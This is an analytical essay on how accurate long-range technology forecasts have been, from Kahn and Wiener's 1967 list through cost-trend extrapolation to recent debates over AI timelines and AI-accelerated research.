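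An earlier study of technology forecasts by the same firm, which Fye and colleagues published in 2013, found a different relationship between range and accuracy. Success rates were 38% at short range, 39% at medium range and 14% at long range. Using similar methods on different documents, Mullins found that 37% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, more than double the earlier rate.

Other scorers have used different tests. In 2017 the technology researcher Jeffrey Funk looked at forty technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs and found that four had passed $10 billion in sales. The historian George Wise compared American predictions from 1890 to 1940 with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and technical experts did little better than anyone else.

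| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Judges' average rating of 2 or better on a five-point scale | About 45% |
| Mullins | Event within 30% of the predicted time span | 33–37% |
| Funk | More than $10 billion in sales | 10% |
| Wise | Prediction fulfilled or in the process of being fulfilled | Under 50% |

These rates do not show that Kahn and Wiener were better forecasters than the editors of *MIT Technology Review*. Entry 40 could come true if doctors gave parents a way to choose the sex of a child, even if sales never reached $10 billion. The editors might have scored far better if Funk had asked only whether each technology existed. The studies also cover different periods and subjects, and in none of them did two groups of forecasters answer the same questions.

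### Whether the question is too broad

If old forecasts prove little, they also can't prove that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended futurists on roughly these lines in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He relied on a new scoring of old predictions that three science fiction writers had made, and thought Isaac Asimov's record was impressive, Arthur C. Clarke's fairly solid and Robert Heinlein's poor. As with Albright's scores, it is unclear how hard the predictions were or how sure the writers felt. The scores are a fair reply to someone who thinks futurists are always wrong, but they give little idea of how far to trust the next futurist.

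Asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible in general may also be a mistake. World population ten years from now is fairly easy to forecast, while the winner of the election after next is close to a coin toss. Even with a crude scoring rule, Mullins found that 41% of forecasts about population succeeded but only 18% of those about the economy. A single hit rate for the hundred forecasts, which range from satellite television to programmed dreams, averages over such differences.

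Muehlhauser thinks the ideal test would compare several methods on a large number of new forecasts, but the results would take at least ten years to arrive. Asking forecasters about 2050 now may be a partial shortcut. Those who are well calibrated and know nothing useful about 2050 should give probabilities close to the base rates, so their answers would show how much they think they can foresee. This works only if people who are well calibrated over months stay well calibrated over decades, which is itself in doubt. Tetlock's study of political experts is slightly encouraging. Muehlhauser had often heard that their accuracy fell toward chance by five years out, but when he checked the scores, the drop was smaller than he had assumed.

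In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for some of the experts' longest forecasts, which ran for up to 25 years. These were made in 1988 and 1997 and concerned things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Someone who always predicted no change would have done well on such questions, so a high score alone would mean little. But Tetlock had put the same questions to specialists and generalists, which gave him a baseline that Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred forecasts lacks. The specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but no better on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

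## The case that computing was predictable, and what it means for AI timelines

Kahn and Wiener's accuracy also varied by subject. Albright sorted the hundred innovations into nine fields: computers and communication, defense, aerospace, materials, the environment, lifestyle, health and humans, biotechnology and agriculture, and infrastructure and transportation. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were hits, while no other field did better than about 50%. Three of the four entries the judges rated highest concern computers or communication.

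The overall hit rate of 45% includes the successes in computing, so the rate for the other fields was lower. For example, if 20 of the 100 entries were about computers and communication, 16 of those were hits, which leaves 29 hits among the other 80, or 36%.

### Albright's explanation

Albright argued that the important trends were already apparent in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper, and this continued for the rest of the century. Greater capability made more complex uses possible. Lower prices let more people afford those uses and made it cheaper to try out new ideas, so more people learned about the technology and contributed to it. Their contributions and the money from new customers kept the trends going.

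Nuclear power had no comparable loop, because hardly anybody could experiment with a reactor at home, as a teenager could with a computer by the late 1970s.

The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Over 33 years, that makes 16.5 doublings, or about a 93,000-fold increase. With that much growth, a forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" could come true even if the forecaster was badly wrong about the rate.

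A forecaster in 1967 could see which way computing was going but had only a rough idea of how fast. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he didn't revise this to every two years until 1975. Anyone who assumed yearly doubling from 1967 to 2000 would have predicted growth of about 8.6 billion times, which is too high by a factor of 93,000.

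Kahn and Wiener wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that broad trends over long periods are "far more recognizable and projectable" than chains of one-off events. Yet they put business computers and human hibernation on the same list, with the same stated confidence.

### Forecasting costs from past data

Albright's explanation implies that people can forecast a technology by extending its past trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and Japanese beer. From every possible starting year in the past, they used only the previous six years of costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead by assuming that the average yearly change would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

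Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The *τ* term comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift, which adds more error with each year of the forecast. Once *τ* is larger than *m*, meaning the forecast covers more years than the data, misjudging the drift accounts for most of the expected error.

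Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, the errors grew with time much as the model predicted. For forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, they found some evidence that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though they had less data at that range.

Computing stands out in their data for its speed, but not for its steadiness:

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Yearly variation (standard deviation of the change in log cost) |
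|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | −39% | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | −10% | 0.15 |
| Polystyrene | −6% | 0.09 |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 0.02 |

Technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year, which complicates the idea that computing was predictable because its trends were steady. With 38 years of transistor prices, the length of Farmer and Lafond's series, their formula forecasts a median fall in cost over the next 33 years by a factor of about 15 million, with a 95% range from about 80,000 to 2.6 billion. That range is far too wide to predict the price of a transistor well, but it strongly supports a forecast that every office will be able to afford a computer.

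The test somewhat favored trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over the full period of the data. A forecaster in 1967 couldn't have known which ones to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. For decades, American experts' forecasts of nuclear costs had been too low by a factor of about three. The method also forecasts the cost of existing technologies, whereas many of Kahn and Wiener's entries were things nobody had built yet.

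Research on trends has since moved beyond costs. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, including research on how technologies spread. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for forecasting the use of technologies that follow an S-curve, in which use grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Its 90% range for the world's solar power in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. The top is about sixteen times the bottom, even though solar power has one of the best-documented trends of any technology and 2050 is nearer now than 2000 was in 1967.

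### Luck, wording and trends that stopped

Albright's panel looked at nine fields, so one might have stood out by luck. Suppose each field had eleven entries, each with a 45% chance of being a hit. Any particular field would then have about a 1.5% chance of nine or more hits, but the chance that at least one of the nine fields would reach that number is about 13%.

Luck is a less plausible explanation if computing had more entries than that, as it probably did. Kahn and Wiener included at least a dozen on computers, telephones, television and copying. If the field had twenty entries, each with a 45% chance of being a hit, sixteen or more would be hits only about once in 650 tries. But entries that depended on the same cheap chips would tend to succeed together, which makes a lucky run more likely than this calculation implies.

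The hit rate for computing also depends on which forecasts a scorer classes as computing. Automated grocery stores, which Kay counted as a miss, could go under either computing or lifestyle. Moving two or three such misses into computing would noticeably lower its hit rate.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) provides better evidence from a separate set of forecasts. It also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies. This makes it less likely that Albright's 80% was a fluke, but the data didn't explain the difference, so they don't show that falling costs were the cause.

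Computing entries may also have been easier to fulfill. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" required a familiar technology to spread, while hibernation required a discovery in biology. Entry 71, on inexpensive high-capacity communication, doesn't specify a price or a capacity. But Kahn and Wiener deserve some credit for the entries on home computers and pocket telephones, which were much less obvious. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, even some inventors and promoters of computers and mobile phones underestimated them. Ken Olsen, a leading figure in the development of the minicomputer, was one of the doubters.

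The hardest problem for Albright's explanation is that other fields also had impressive trends in 1967. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixty years, while Moore had published his observation about chips only two years earlier. A forecaster who trusted the longest trend would have chosen aviation over computing, but the speed record for a crewed jet has not been broken since 1976.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry on technological forecasting, such mistakes are hard to avoid because exponential growth looks the same as the early part of a curve that later flattens. Albright's loop might have helped a forecaster distinguish chips from aircraft, since faster jets didn't make it cheaper to design the next jet. But nobody seems to have tested whether people can identify such loops in advance, which is much harder than seeing them afterward.

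### Computers as collaborators

Albright advised forecasters to look for sustained trends in the technologies underlying the one they care about. Muehlhauser draws no lesson for AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability) in the main text of his two studies. Any such lesson from the hundred innovations is therefore an inference, although Kahn and Wiener did write about intelligent machines.

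In entry 76, Kahn and Wiener predict that people will use computers widely for professional work such as translation, medical diagnosis and design, and to some degree as an "intellectual collaborator". By 2000 engineers routinely designed things on computers, but machine translation was poor and few people would have called their computer a collaborator. A judge could reasonably have marked the prediction right or wrong. "True" artificial intelligence comes first on their list of less likely developments, for which their odds allow anything from a 17% to an 83% chance.

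Kahn and Wiener were this cautious about AI even though they expected enormous progress in hardware. They measured a computer's performance by dividing its memory size by the time it took to add two numbers. They wrote that this figure had risen tenfold every two or three years for about fifteen years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of between 100 billion and 10 quadrillion by 2000. Even if progress slowed considerably, they thought it could still improve by a factor of 100,000 to 10 billion. They expected that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass some of the most humanlike intellectual abilities, perhaps including some creative ones.

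Kahn and Wiener's measure grows very fast because it combines gains in memory and speed. If memory and speed had each doubled every two years, the measure would have grown by a factor of about 8.6 billion by 2000. That increase is less than a tenth of their lower projection but within the range they gave for a slowdown.

Two AI pioneers made bolder forecasts at the time than Kahn and Wiener did. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. But Kahn and Wiener were not obviously more careful than the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the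 twentieth century. Their even money bet was very close to that.

### Whether a hardware trend can date an ability

To use a hardware trend to predict when computers will gain an ability, a forecaster has to know how much computing power the ability needs and whether it needs anything else. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about ten trillion operations a second, and he expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The fastest supercomputer exceeded that speed by 2002, earlier than he had forecast, but nobody had a program with humanlike abilities in 2010.

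Programmers lacked ideas and data as well as computing speed. Today's language models use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers published in 2017. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented it two years earlier. If so, the date depended partly on when somebody happened to combine the ideas behind it, which nobody could have predicted from a chart of chip prices.

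Albright's result has the same problem. Most of the successful computing forecasts predicted that people would use existing kinds of machines more widely once they were cheap. Falling costs affect adoption much more directly than they affect whether a machine can reason, so an 80% hit rate for computers and communication is weak evidence that anyone in 1967 could have predicted when true AI would arrive.

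Many forecasters now avoid part of this problem by extrapolating trends in what AI can do. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, or the time horizon published by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They don't need to guess how much computing power a mind requires, but they do have to decide whether a high score means that AI can do the job in practice.

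### Forecasts that were too slow

Kahn and Wiener mostly erred by expecting innovations that came late or not at all. Recent forecasts about AI have often underestimated progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting political events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

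| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
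| Solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

In December 2024, the researchers expected a wait of about thirty years on the mathematics problem, nearly as long as Kahn and Wiener's, but it took less than two.

These misses are related. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, which made several of them wrong together. Kay, by contrast, thought Kahn and Wiener went wrong in 1967 because they expected a period of rapid progress to continue, and outside electronics it didn't. A forecaster who learned from their errors to distrust rapid progress would have done badly on AI in 2025, but trusting it because of what happened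 in 2025 could repeat their mistake. Forecasters also seem to have no general bias to correct for, because Fye et al. found that technology forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

Todd's comparison has limits. Most of the forecasts looked no more than a year or two ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

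Prominent claims about AI have done worse than the forecasts Todd examined. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven widely publicized predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five predictions chosen for their publicity are a poor sample, but the choice of forecasts affects the verdict here as much as it did with the hundred innovations.

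### Near dates and longer waits

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who makes one of the strongest arguments for short AI timelines, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2024 AI models could barely solve high school math competition problems, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI could improve as quickly at AI research because such research rewards the abilities that AI showed in mathematics: trying enormous numbers of well-defined ideas, combining results from different fields and checking whether something works.

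The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it.

Patel also has evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But Patel accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at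 ordinary jobs as a result.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He doubts that better AI will keep producing better AI when the supply of computer chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. He puts the chance of such a runaway loop over the next three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%.

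The feedback loop in this debate resembles the one Albright described, in which cheaper computers brought in more users and inventors, and people built more factories. But Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what software could do without more hardware. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and for most of that time computing improved at a roughly steady exponential rate. That history gives Erdil some support, though Farmer and Lafond cite studies suggesting that computing has improved faster than exponentially over longer periods. The history is also only a partial guide, because people still had to do the research.

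Farmer and Lafond's formula gives another reason for wide ranges. The faster AI trend that Todd describes began only in 2024, so a forecast for 2030 extends the trend for longer than it has lasted, and a forecast for 2040 extends it for many times longer. If AI progress behaves at all like Farmer and Lafond's cost data, most of the expected error would come from misjudging the trend, which could make Patel's dates too early or Erdil's too late. The formula applies only loosely, because neither Patel nor Erdil relies on a trend line alone.

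Erdil and Kokotajlo at least give probabilities and dates, which Kahn and Wiener didn't do for individual innovations. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, so people can check this forecast within about a year.
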